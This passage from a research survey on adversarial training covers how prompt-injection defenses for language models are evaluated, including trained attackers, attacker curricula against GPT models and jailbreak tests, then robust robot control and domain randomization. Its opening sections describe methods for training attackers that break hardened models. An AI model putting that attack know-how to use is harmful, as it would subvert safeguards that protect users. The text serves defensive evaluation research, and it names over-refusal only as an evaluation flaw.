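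The fixed attacks also ranked the defenses wrongly. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT looked better than ACT against the fixed attacks but worse against the new attackers. The trained attacker's 37.0% success rate against ACT on that model is almost certainly too low, because the fixed attacks averaged 39.3% with one attempt each, so an attacker that reused the best of them would have done better. On a fourth model, Gemma-4-E4B, the new attackers broke at least 96% of cases with either defense.

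### False signs of robustness

A low attack success rate may mean only that the attacker was weak. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 75% of cases. A useless defense added to that model would therefore have shown 0% attack success on the fixed test. Testers can catch this problem by first running every attack on an undefended system. Some image classifiers can also make an attacker look weak by hiding the gradients the attack relies on, which is called gradient masking.

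A defender can also resist attacks by no longer doing its job. On the model Phi-4-reasoning, attacks succeeded less often after BCT (about 42%) than after ACT (49.5%). But on clean tasks from another benchmark, BCT cut the model's accuracy from 69.6% to 6.7%, while ACT cut it only to 66.8%. Shah and colleagues therefore also report how often a defended model both resists the injection and completes the user's task, a measure on which a model that refuses everything scores zero.

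An average success rate can hide the attacker that matters most. In the human competition, only 0.3% of submissions succeeded against one pairing of model and defense, yet participants beat that challenge. Reporting only the best attacker's success rate can also be misleading. If five attackers each break a different fifth of the test cases, the best of them scores 20%, but someone who can use all five breaks every case. The share of cases that at least one attacker breaks, which is 100% in this example, measures their combined success.

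The scoring can also overstate the attacker's success. Nasr and colleagues found that their trained attackers sometimes earned high scores without achieving the real goal, so they checked successful attacks by hand.

The hardest problem to recognize is a new attacker that failed to learn. In a separate test of jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues trained attackers that elicited every harmful behavior in the test from the undefended Qwen3-8B and none from the ACT version, even with 40 attempts per behavior. The ACT version may be robust, or the attackers may have failed to learn against it, since success against an undefended model doesn't show that an attacker can learn against a defended one.

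Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, explain why this can go wrong. Their attacker, a small language model, writes a group of $K$ attacks for each case, and training reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If all of them fail, they receive the same reward and there is no success to reinforce. With a success probability of $s$ per attempt, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

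$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

If each attack succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that a group of ten includes at least one success is 9.6% when $s$ is 1%, but 0.1% when $s$ is 0.01%. An attacker that starts out weak enough may therefore never succeed.

When the team trained attackers directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, the attackers broke 0% of cases within ten attempts. The team then used the same training algorithm and data to train one attacker against progressively harder models, first GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. This attacker broke 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. Both models had been vulnerable all along, and the first attackers scored 0% because their training had failed.

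The sequence had to be gradual. An attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra reached only 1.6%. Before training on Terra, it had failed in all 1,800 attempts against that model, whereas the attacker that had also trained on Luna broke 6.1% of cases within ten attempts, which was enough for learning to start. Yin and colleagues note that 1,800 failures don't prove a success rate of zero. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.17% at the 95% confidence level.

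Similarly, in chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to beat an early version of a program but none of the later ones. They suspect that it won too rarely against the later versions to learn how to beat them.

A borrowed attacker, meaning one trained against other defenders, can be a harder test than a fresh one. The attacker trained up to Terra broke 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna within ten attempts, without any training on that model, while the same attacker before any training broke none. But borrowed attackers can also be too weak. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against frozen defenders did worse against defenders they hadn't trained against, so an evaluation needs both borrowed and fresh attackers.

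### Why the number of attempts matters

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time sounds rare, but an attacker may be able to try again. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.01$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 9.6% for ten attempts, 63% for 100, and about 99.97% for 800 ($1-0.99^{800}$). An attack success rate therefore means little unless the number of attempts is also reported.

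The formula applies to one case at a time, and putting an average rate into it can give badly wrong answers. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time on average across a set of prompts. If every prompt has a 1% rate, 800 attempts on each prompt will break nearly all of them. If a tenth of the prompts have a 10% rate and the rest can't be broken, the same number of attempts will break only a tenth of them.

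Real data lie between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. The results for each request followed the formula. For most of the models, however, the average over all requests approached 100% much more slowly than the formula would predict from an average rate, because a few requests had extremely low success rates.

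Attempts by an adaptive attacker aren't independent either. A search that uses feedback from its failures can improve and succeed sooner than the formula predicts. It can also get stuck on variations of one idea, so hundreds of further attempts add almost nothing. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. If each query had had an independent 1% chance of success in every scenario, 800 queries would have broken practically all 29 scenarios instead of 69% of them.

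### Controls for comparing one adversary with many

The most obvious control is to equalize total compute, but adversaries that share a fixed budget each get less training. A single experiment therefore usually can't equalize both total compute and attacker strength, so the researcher can run two. In the first, the population and the single adversary get the same total budget. In the second, each member of the population gets as much training as the single adversary had, and another single-adversary run gets the population's whole budget. The researcher can check strength by testing all the adversaries on a reference defender that none of them trained against.

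The defenders also need the same number of attacked examples or episodes and the same ordinary tasks. Otherwise the defender trained against a population may do better only because it had more training. Each set-up should be run with several random seeds, because one lucky run can look like an effect of varied attackers.

The attackers used for the final test must be new to both defenders. The evaluator trains new attackers against each finished defender, with equal budgets and several starting points, and includes at least one kind of attack that neither defender met in training. Reusing attackers from the training population would favor the defender that trained against them. If the new attackers never succeed, they need an easier start, such as training against a sequence of weaker defenders, before a zero success rate can count as evidence of robustness.

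Results should include the attackers' mean success rate, the strongest attacker's success rate, the share of cases that at least one attacker breaks, and performance on ordinary tasks. Both defenders must face the same number of attackers and attempts, because the worst result out of 50 attacks will usually be worse than the worst out of five. Training against a population of attackers may improve the mean and leave the worst case unchanged. The defender then handles common attacks better, but someone who finds the remaining weakness can exploit it as easily as before.

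## Populations of adversaries in simulated robot control

Some of the most direct comparisons between training against one adversary and training against several come from simulated robots. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and use small neural networks in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Its standard robots include the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant, and the two-legged Half-Cheetah and Walker2d, which move in a flat plane. The robots earn reward mainly for moving forward.

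### One adversary that pushes at chosen points

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, wanted robots trained in simulation to keep working when their mass or the friction of the ground differed from the simulation. No designer can list every way a simulator may be wrong, so the team treated the simulator's errors as extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force opposing motion at the point of contact. They trained an adversary to apply such forces, and expected that a robot that could withstand the most harmful ones would also cope with altered physics.

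The team chose by hand where the adversary could push: the foot on Hopper, both feet on Walker2d, and the torso and both feet on Half-Cheetah. The robot learned for a number of updates while the adversary stayed frozen, then the adversary learned while the robot stayed frozen, and the cycle repeated.

For each task, the team trained 50 policies with different random seeds. Even when tested without disturbances, the adversarially trained policies received higher average rewards than ordinary ones on all four of the harder tasks. Adversarial training also raised the best single policy's reward on Half-Cheetah (from 5,093 to 5,444) and Walker2d (from 5,418 to 5,854), but not on Hopper (3,614 and 3,590) or a swimming robot (358 and 354). On those two, the adversary seems to have made bad policies rarer without improving the best one.

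The adversarially trained robots also performed better when mass and friction were altered, and when Pinto and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished policy. They attribute the last result to the robots' having trained against similar adversaries. The new adversaries pushed at the same points as the old ones, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. The experiments also compared training against one adversary only with training against none, not with training against several.

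### An adversary in the robot's own motors

Choosing where to push takes knowledge of each robot. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, avoided this by letting the adversary interfere with the robot's own motor commands. In one version, the adversary's command replaces the robot's with probability $\alpha$ at each step, which resembles a sudden shove. In the other, called the noisy version, the motors always receive a blend of the robot's command $a$ and the adversary's command $\bar a$:

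$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a.$$

This is more like a steady force, such as extra weight.

In the replacement version, some deterministic policy is always optimal for the robot, and the game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies. Tessler and colleagues prove that neither is guaranteed in the noisy version, where the robot's best policy may have to choose actions randomly. Their experiments used deterministic networks for both the robot and the adversary, so they may have excluded the best policy in the noisy version.

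The noisy version was also harder to train. On Hopper, the replacement version worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and got steadily worse outside that range. With the noisy version, slight changes in the settings could change the results radically. Both versions beat ordinary training on most robots, even in tests without disturbances. But the replacement version did worse than ordinary training on the inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, possibly because the adversary was too strong for that task.

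A robot trained with the noisy objective improved almost as much when the adversary took no part in collecting the training data. This matters for work on populations because much of the benefit may come from how the objective changes learning rather than from practice against attacks.

Tessler and colleagues normally updated the robot several times for each update of the adversary. When they strengthened the adversary by reversing this ratio, the robot performed worse. They suggest that the robot may have had too few updates, or that both sides may have settled too quickly on a poor solution. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a similar problem with the method of Pinto and colleagues. The adversary can learn faster than the robot and apply such strong forces that training becomes unstable.

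### A new opponent for every episode

Vinitsky and colleagues call their method Robustness via Adversary Populations. It builds on the noisy version, but adds the adversary's command to the robot's instead of blending the two. The method limits each command separately, because if it limited only their sum, a robot could cancel a push by always commanding its motors at full power.

Training starts with one network for the robot and $n$ networks for the adversaries, all with random weights. At the start of each episode, the program picks one adversary uniformly at random to act until the episode ends. The adversary receives the same observations as the robot. After 100,000 simulator steps, a standard learning algorithm called PPO updates all the networks together, using every episode to train the robot but only the episodes in which an adversary acted to train that adversary. This cycle repeats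 700 times. The objective does not reward the adversaries for being different from one another.

The robot trains for 70 million steps no matter how many adversaries there are. A single adversary learns from all 70 million steps, while each of three adversaries learns from about 23 million and each of five from 14 million. Training with several adversaries takes no more running time than training with one, because the computer can process their networks together.

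A high reward in training may only mean that the adversary is weak, so the team picked the training settings that worked best on robots with altered mass and friction. They then trained each set-up with ten seeds and tested it on eight further variations, in which some surfaces had high friction and others low. The table gives each set-up's average reward over these eight held-out tests and, below it, the reward on the test where it did worst.

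| Robot | Score | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Average | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| | Worst test | 410 | 490 | 600 | 580 |
| Half-Cheetah | Average | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| | Worst test | 4,400 | 5,110 | 4,960 | 5,560 |
| Ant | Average | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |
| | Worst test | 130 | 420 | 210 | 160 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one raised Hopper's average by 75%. Half-Cheetah's average rose 13% with five adversaries. Ant's rose 2% with three and did not rise with five.

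Hopper's improvement comes almost entirely from five of the eight tests, where the score rose from about 1,170 with one adversary to 2,190 with three. The standard deviations on these tests are large, between 540 and 750. If they measure variation between the ten training runs, the gap is still nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the other three tests, the robot scored about 500 when trained with one adversary, 600 with three and 560 with none. A robot trained with domain randomization scored about 1,700 on those tests, so much higher scores were possible.

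On Ant, four of the tests were easy and four were hard. Training with three adversaries raised the score on the easy tests slightly, from about 5,550 to 5,770. The average on the hard tests fell from 850 to about 770, so the population may have hurt slightly there. The score on the worst test was highest with a single adversary, but scores on that test vary so much that this could be noise.

None of the eight tests includes an adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the tests change friction in ways that a push through the motors probably can't imitate. The table therefore measures how well the robots cope with unfamiliar physics, not how exploitable they are.

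Training against a single adversary may also have been a weak baseline. On the altered robots that Vinitsky and colleagues used to choose settings, it lowered Hopper's score from 1,182 to 1,094 and changed the other two robots' scores by about 1% or less. Pinto and colleagues had found clear benefits from one adversary. Vinitsky's team suspects that the results differ because Pinto's team chose by hand where the adversary could attack. If so, a designer who knows where a robot is vulnerable might get some of the benefit of a population from one well-placed adversary.

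### Swapping adversaries between training runs

To test whether the robots had overfitted to their adversaries, the team swapped adversaries between robots trained with different seeds. A robot trained against one adversary did well against that adversary and very badly against those from other seeds. A robot trained against three adversaries did about as well against those from other seeds as against its own.

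The result for the single adversary is convincing. The borrowed adversaries had the same powers as the familiar one, so the robot had learned to handle one adversary rather than the whole threat model. The result for three adversaries is harder to interpret, because each score averages over the three borrowed adversaries and could hide one that topples the robot every time.

The borrowed adversaries in the three-adversary test had also learned from a third as many steps, so they may have been weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the robots trained against three adversaries also did better on the altered physics, which suggests a real gain in robustness. That argument is reasonable for Hopper but would be weak for Ant, whose scores barely changed. Training new adversaries against both kinds of robot would have settled the question.

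### Why three adversaries, and why more than one?

The team tried populations of up to eleven adversaries on Hopper, with ten seeds for each size. They stopped at eleven because the machines ran out of memory. Scores on the held-out tests rose up to three adversaries and then roughly declined. Half-Cheetah did best with five, the largest population the team tried on it, so three is not the best size for every task.

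Vinitsky and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns, because each adversary in a larger population gets less training. With eleven adversaries, each learns from only about 6.4 million steps, so the robot may learn to exploit weak opponents instead of preparing for strong ones. The experiments don't establish that this caused the decline, which could also have come from sampling the adversaries uniformly. If only one adversary has discovered a dangerous attack, the robot meets it in a third of its episodes with three adversaries, but in only an eleventh with eleven.

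In its review of earlier work on continuous control, *DiffFP* likewise mentions diminishing returns from larger populations, as well as the extra computation required and sensitivity to how the adversaries are tuned.

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that several adversaries may help because they provide a useful mixture of attacks or because they make it more likely that one adversary is strong, but say that they have no compelling theoretical explanation. They also didn't test a single adversary with a random input.

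Tessler and colleagues found that their robots did better when the adversary learned slowly, and splitting the training among three adversaries slows each one's learning. Some of the improvement on Hopper could therefore come from the adversaries learning more slowly rather than from their variety. A simple control would be to train against a single adversary that learns from only a third of the episodes. If this worked as well as training against the population, the number of adversaries would not explain the improvement.

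### Training on the worst few

As the crosswind example showed, training on a uniform average can leave a robot defenseless against one of its adversaries. The adversarial herd of Dong and colleagues is meant to prevent this by training the robot against only the few most harmful adversaries, an idea Vinitsky and colleagues had suggested. In each round, the program plays all ten adversaries in the herd against the robot, ranks them by how much they hurt it, and trains only the three most harmful. It then plays and ranks all ten again, collects the same number of episodes with each of the new top three, and updates the robot on those episodes.

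The team also ran a harsher test than the swap test. They stopped training each robot, then trained a new adversary to minimize its reward, and repeated this with ten seeds. The adversaries pushed at chosen points on the robot's body, as in the work of Pinto and colleagues. The table shows the robots' normalized rewards against these new adversaries, where higher is better. TRPO and PPO are common learning algorithms, and the uniform population is the method of Vinitsky and colleagues with ten adversaries.

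| Robot and algorithm | One adversary | Uniform population | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Half-Cheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Training against the herd worked better than training against a single adversary in five of the six comparisons and equally well in the other. Training against the uniform population did much less well. It was clearly better than training against one adversary on Hopper with TRPO, clearly worse on Hopper with PPO, and within 0.05 of it everywhere else. It could also hurt performance when there was no disturbance. On Walker2d with TRPO, undisturbed robots scored 0.43 if they had trained against the uniform population and 0.84 if they had trained against one adversary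 or the herd.

These results suggest that adding more adversaries is not enough by itself. They don't quite contradict the earlier gains on Hopper, because those came from three or five adversaries that acted through the motors. Ten adversaries is also well past the number at which Hopper's scores peaked. Some of the herd's advantages are uncertain. On Half-Cheetah with PPO, for example, its score of 0.51 has a standard deviation of 0.43.

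One experiment suggests that the herd's success comes from letting only the worst three adversaries learn in each round, rather than from training the robot against the worst three. When Dong and colleagues let all ten adversaries learn in every round on Hopper, the reward against a newly trained adversary fell from 0.84 to 0.63, no better than the uniform population's 0.70. These robots did badly even against the worst adversary in their own training group.

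Which adversaries learn seems to matter a lot, possibly because adversaries left out of an update keep their old attacks. If the robot becomes vulnerable to one of those attacks again, the adversary that uses it returns to the worst three and the robot has to train against it again. When all ten keep learning against the current robot, the old attacks can disappear from the group. Dong and colleagues don't test this explanation.

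Dong and colleagues also don't say whether the other methods received the same total number of simulator steps as the herd, which has to play all ten adversaries against the robot twice in every round just to rank them. A single adversary given as many steps as the whole herd might have done better than the one in the table.

In *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, the same researchers (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the group of adversaries with a distribution over them, and searched for the worst distribution instead of the worst single adversary. The robot trains to raise its lowest rewards under that distribution, so that good results against weak adversaries can't make up for bad results against strong ones. They report better robustness than earlier methods, and offer a simplified version that performs almost as well with less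 computing.

### Robust control since 2025

Several recent methods keep one adversary and try to make training against it more stable. *UACER* (2025) uses an ensemble of critics, the networks that estimate how much reward the robot can still expect. It also caps the adversary's force separately for each task to keep the robot's policy from collapsing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports that its robots kept improving as their adversary grew stronger, while the rewards of competing methods often fluctuated or rose more slowly.

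*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader comparison, but it does not include populations of adversaries. It tested 17 methods for robust reinforcement learning, including that of Pinto and colleagues, under 273 kinds and degrees of disturbance. On a normalized scale, the robust methods beat ordinary ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the most severe. Each method used its own training procedure and budget, so the benchmark was not designed to compare them at equal compute.

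Chen and colleagues also found that the disturbance a method was built for doesn't reliably predict where it will do best. One method, which trains the robot against an adversary that falsifies its observations, did better than the others when either observations or motor commands were disturbed. So training against one kind of attack can protect against another, and a population that covers more kinds of attack won't necessarily protect against more kinds of disturbance.

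Researchers working on teams of cooperating agents have tried the explicit reward for variety that Vinitsky and colleagues left out. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such method, ROMANCE, which trains a group of attackers to lower the team's reward and to behave differently from one another. ROMANCE measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart probability distributions are. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing adversarial training often overfits to the disturbances it uses, and propose an adversary that acts at random. This resembles the single randomized adversary that Vinitsky and colleagues asked about, though in a different setting.

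None of this settles whether several adversaries beat one at equal compute, partly because careful testing takes so much compute itself. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) gave every method the same 2 million training steps, then tested the trained robots against a large set of learned attackers. Evaluating six methods took about 8,292 hours of processor time for each simulated environment, while Vinitsky and colleagues estimate about 22,000 hours for all their main experiments on three robots, including training. A study that trained strong new attackers against every population size and every seed would need far more compute for evaluation than for training.

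## Random environments instead of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues trained robots against adversaries and then tested them with altered mass and friction. A designer who expects such changes could prepare a robot for them more directly, through domain randomization. Write $\xi$ for the randomly drawn settings of the environment, $P$ for the designer's distribution over them, and $J(\theta,\xi)$ for the score that a robot with weights $\theta$ can expect under those settings. Domain randomization aims at

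$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right],$$

whereas a worst-case objective over the same settings would be

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\xi}\;J(\theta,\xi).$$

Training against adversaries drawn uniformly from a population also maximizes an average, but the adversaries keep learning to lower that average, whereas the designer's choice of $P$ stays fixed.

### From camera images to a robot arm

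Roboticists adopted the method because simulators never quite match reality. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate simple objects on a table using only crude simulated images, each with random textures, lights, camera position and clutter. They hoped that, with enough variation in training, the network would process a real photograph as one more variant. The typical error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones.

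*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to physics. A simulated arm learned to push a puck to a target while the program varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each link, the friction of the puck, the noise in the sensors and the delay between commands. The team then ran the trained network on a real arm without further training. The arm succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, and in 91% after the team stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck.

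That network had a memory, so it could infer the physics of its environment from the arm's recent movements. A network without memory succeeded in 8 of 12 trials after randomized training and in none of 10 after training without randomization. There were few trials, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of what to vary mattered a great deal. When the team left sensor noise out of training, the success rate of the network with memory fell from 89% to 25%. It fell to 29% when they instead kept the delay between commands constant, and to 48% when they kept the puck's friction constant.

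### Random physics against learned adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues compared their populations of adversaries with domain randomization on the same three robots. They gave randomization an advantage by drawing mass and friction from the same ranges that they used to validate every method. The table shows each robot's average reward over those ranges, its average on the eight held-out friction tests, and its reward on the worst of the eight. The population has three adversaries for Hopper and Ant and five for Half-Cheetah.

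| Robot | Score | No adversary | Population | Randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Validation ranges | 1,182 | 2,039 | 2,662 |
| | Held-out average | 472 | 1,598 | 1,636 |
| | Worst held-out test | 410 | 600 | 1,560 |
| Half-Cheetah | Validation ranges | 5,659 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| | Held-out average | 5,592 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| | Worst held-out test | 4,400 | 5,560 | 2,800 |
| Ant | Validation ranges | 6,336 | 6,432 | 6,743 |
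| | Held-out average | 2,908 | 3,272 | 3,613 |
| | Worst held-out test | 130 | 210 | 700 |

Randomization won on Hopper and Ant. On Hopper's held-out tests, the robot trained against the population and the one trained with randomization had nearly equal average scores. But the population-trained robot did well on five tests and badly on three, while the randomized one scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight. Randomization is therefore the better choice here for the worst case, even though it trains only for average performance.

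On Half-Cheetah, randomization did badly even on the ranges it had trained on. The robot performed much better at low friction than elsewhere, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that it gave up performance at other values to get there, which training for a high average allows. That can't be the whole explanation, because the robot with no special training averaged 5,659 over the same ranges, far more than the randomized robot. Training must therefore have failed to maximize the average, and the team also partly blames optimization.

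The original friction range ran from 0.1 to 0.9 times the simulator's normal value. When the team moved it to 0.5 to 1.5, randomization produced the most robust robot. The new range includes normal friction, which the old one left out, and excludes the slipperiest ground. The method was otherwise the same, so a designer who tried only the first range might have wrongly concluded that randomization doesn't work on this robot.

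Vinitsky and colleagues see it as an advantage that training with adversaries avoids this tuning. But someone still has to choose how strong an adversary can be, and Tessler's team found that Hopper did well only within a narrow range of adversary strengths.

A program can help choose the ranges, though the designer still decides which quantities to vary. *Physical AI* (2026) describes automatic domain randomization, in which each range starts narrow and widens whenever the robot performs well enough within it. OpenAI used this method to train a real robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, according to the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026).

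### Training on the worst draws

A trainer can keep the random draws and change what the robot learns from them. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, maximize the average score over only the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of environments:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\;\middle|\;J(\theta,\xi)\le Q_\epsilon(\theta)\right].$$

Here $Q_\epsilon(\theta)$ is the score that the robot falls below in a fraction $\epsilon$ of environments. With $\epsilon=1$ this is ordinary domain randomization, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. In each round, the program draws 240 environments, runs one episode in each, and updates the robot on the lowest-scoring episodes. (The adversarial herd of Dong and colleagues does much the same with learned adversaries.)

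The team tested this on Hopper, varying its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The 10th percentile in the table is the reward the robot exceeded 90% of the time.

| Share of episodes used for training | Mean reward | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment, no randomization | 1,710 | 414 |
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 |
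| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Training on the worst 10% of episodes instead of all of them lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst half did not improve the 10th percentile, and training on the worst 5% instead of the worst 10% lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile. At 5%, only 12 episodes are left for each update. The method also needs some ordinary training first, because concentrating on the worst episodes from the start made learning unstable. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that a robot that learns mostly from its failures may not explore enough to find good behavior.

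### Learning what to draw

EPOpt still draws its environments blindly and then discards most of the episodes. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, instead learn which settings to draw. A group of 10 or 15 small policies proposes settings within the designer's ranges. The robot runs one episode in each proposed environment and one in the default environment. Another network, the discriminator, looks at a recorded episode $\tau$ and estimates the probability $D$ that it came from an altered environment. The policy that proposed the settings receives the reward

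$$r=\log D(\text{altered}\mid\tau),$$

so it earns more when the robot's behavior gives the alteration away. The update rule also pushes the policies apart so that they propose different settings. This is a population with the explicit pressure toward variety that Vinitsky and colleagues left out, though its members choose physics rather than forces.

In a simulated moon landing, the team varied the strength of the main engine between 8 and 20, where weaker engines make landing harder. A lander trained on strengths drawn uniformly from this range still failed with weak engines. A lander trained on learned draws did nearly as well as one trained on the hard range of 8 to 11, which its designers had picked by hand. The learned draws were roughly uniform for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the lander had mastered those, and finally moved to weak ones.

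The team also ran both kinds of policy on two real robot arms, with 125 trials per method in each setting. The policies trained on learned draws performed similarly or better, and their results were more consistent.

The reward measures whether the robot behaves differently, which is only a proxy for whether it does badly. It can also favor environments where the robot almost always fails. In the team's first attempt, the range of engine strengths started at 6, but below about 8 the lander almost always hits the ground too fast. The program kept proposing these weak engines, and the lander learned very little. The team fixed this by narrowing the range by hand.

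### Rewarding environments that can be solved

An adversary rewarded only for lowering the defender's score has an even stronger incentive to build impossible environments. Suppose the robot in the crosswind can also face a hurricane that topples it however it walks. Every way of walking then has a worst-case score of 0, so the max-min objective ranks them all equally.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses regret instead, the gap between the best achievable score in an environment and the defender's score. In the hurricane, every way of walking has a regret of 0 because nothing would have helped, so the hurricane no longer affects which one is chosen. Careful walking scores 7 and the right lean scores 10, so careful walking has a regret of 3 in either wind. Leaning north has a regret of 0 in a north wind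 but 10 in a south wind. Careful walking therefore has the smallest maximum regret.

Since nobody knows the best achievable score in a complicated environment, the team's method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. An adversary builds an environment with settings $\xi$, and both agents attempt it. If $U^{\xi}$ is the score in that environment, the estimated regret is

$$U^{\xi}(\text{second agent})-U^{\xi}(\text{defender}).$$

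The adversary and the second agent learn to increase this number, and the defender learns to reduce it. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible environment, because both agents fail. If agents get more reward for solving a task faster, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest task that the second agent can solve and the defender can't, so tasks get harder as the defender improves. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and second agent respond as well as they jointly can, the defender's maximum regret is as small as possible. They don't prove that training reaches such an equilibrium.

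In their main experiment, the adversary built mazes by placing a start, a goal and blocks on a grid. The team then tested the defenders on mazes that people had designed, running 50 trials per method on each maze.

| Training | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |
| Adversary that lowers the defender's score | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Random placement scatters blocks and almost never produces a corridor, while the score-lowering adversary can wall off the goal. The team also tried populations of score-lowering adversaries and defenders. These defenders learned to solve mazes about as short as those solved by defenders trained on random placement. Every adversary received a fresh random input for each maze, so even a single adversary could vary its mazes. In this task, neither a population nor a random input made up for a badly chosen reward. PAIRED runs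 two agents through every maze, so part of its advantage may come from the additional simulation.

### Failures that random sampling misses

Domain randomization covers the settings a designer thought to list, roughly in proportion to how often they come up. An adversary instead searches for the worst case its threat model allows, however unlikely that case would be by chance.

Suppose a robot arm has eight randomized settings, as one of the arms in Mehta and colleagues' work did, and gets stuck only when all eight fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges. The chance of this in one episode is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million. The arm of Peng and colleagues trained on about a million episodes. The chance of meeting the failure at least once in that many is

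$$1-(1-10^{-8})^{10^6}\approx 1\%.$$

So 99 out of 100 such training runs would never encounter it.

Encountering a failure in training isn't always enough for the robot to learn to avoid it, either. If the arm gets stuck whenever four particular settings are that low, it will get stuck about 100 times in a million episodes. If each failure lowers the score by 10 points, avoiding all of them raises the average by only 0.001. Training on the average score will therefore not remove the failures if avoiding them lowers the score in every other episode by even 0.01 points. Training on the worst tenth would give these failures more weight, but only in rounds where one occurs, which is about one round in 42 with 240 draws per round.

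An adversary that controls all eight settings could find the failure quickly if the arm performs a little worse each time the adversary lowers a setting. If the arm works perfectly until the last setting drops, the adversary gets no sign that it is getting closer and may do no better than random sampling. An adversary that can only apply force through the motors, as in the experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues, can't change friction.

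Randomized training can make a system robust to variations the designer didn't include. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on the worst tenth of episodes while varying everything except its torso mass. The policy still coped with a broad range of torso masses, though not as well as when mass varied in training too.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how often a wrong goal must fail in randomly chosen training environments for an AI system to learn the right one. In one task, a simulated mouse earns reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always heads for the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. The team varied the share of training mazes with the cheese somewhere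 else, from 10% down to 0.001%, and then tested the mice only on mazes where the cheese was not in the corner.

After training with domain randomization, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in around 10% of the training mazes. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold, and in a third task about 1% was enough. The team also proved a general version of this result, for scores between 0 and 1 and training that stops once a policy's average score is within a set margin of the best possible. If the share of environments that expose a wrong goal is no larger than that margin, a policy with that goal can still score well enough.

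The team compared this with methods that keep a store of the environments with the highest estimated regret and train on those repeatedly. In the corner task, all of them taught the right goal when 1% of mazes were revealing. The strongest version also made small edits to stored environments and used a solver to calculate the best possible score. It succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing environments that the team tried. When the share was zero, an editing method could succeed only if its edits could turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one.

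A designer rarely has such a solver. The editing method did worse than plain randomization on the keys and chests task when it used a practical estimate of regret, based on the best score the agent had achieved in an environment. The agent seldom scored well in the revealing environments by chance, so the estimate understated how much better the agent could have done.

### Randomization and environment design since 2023

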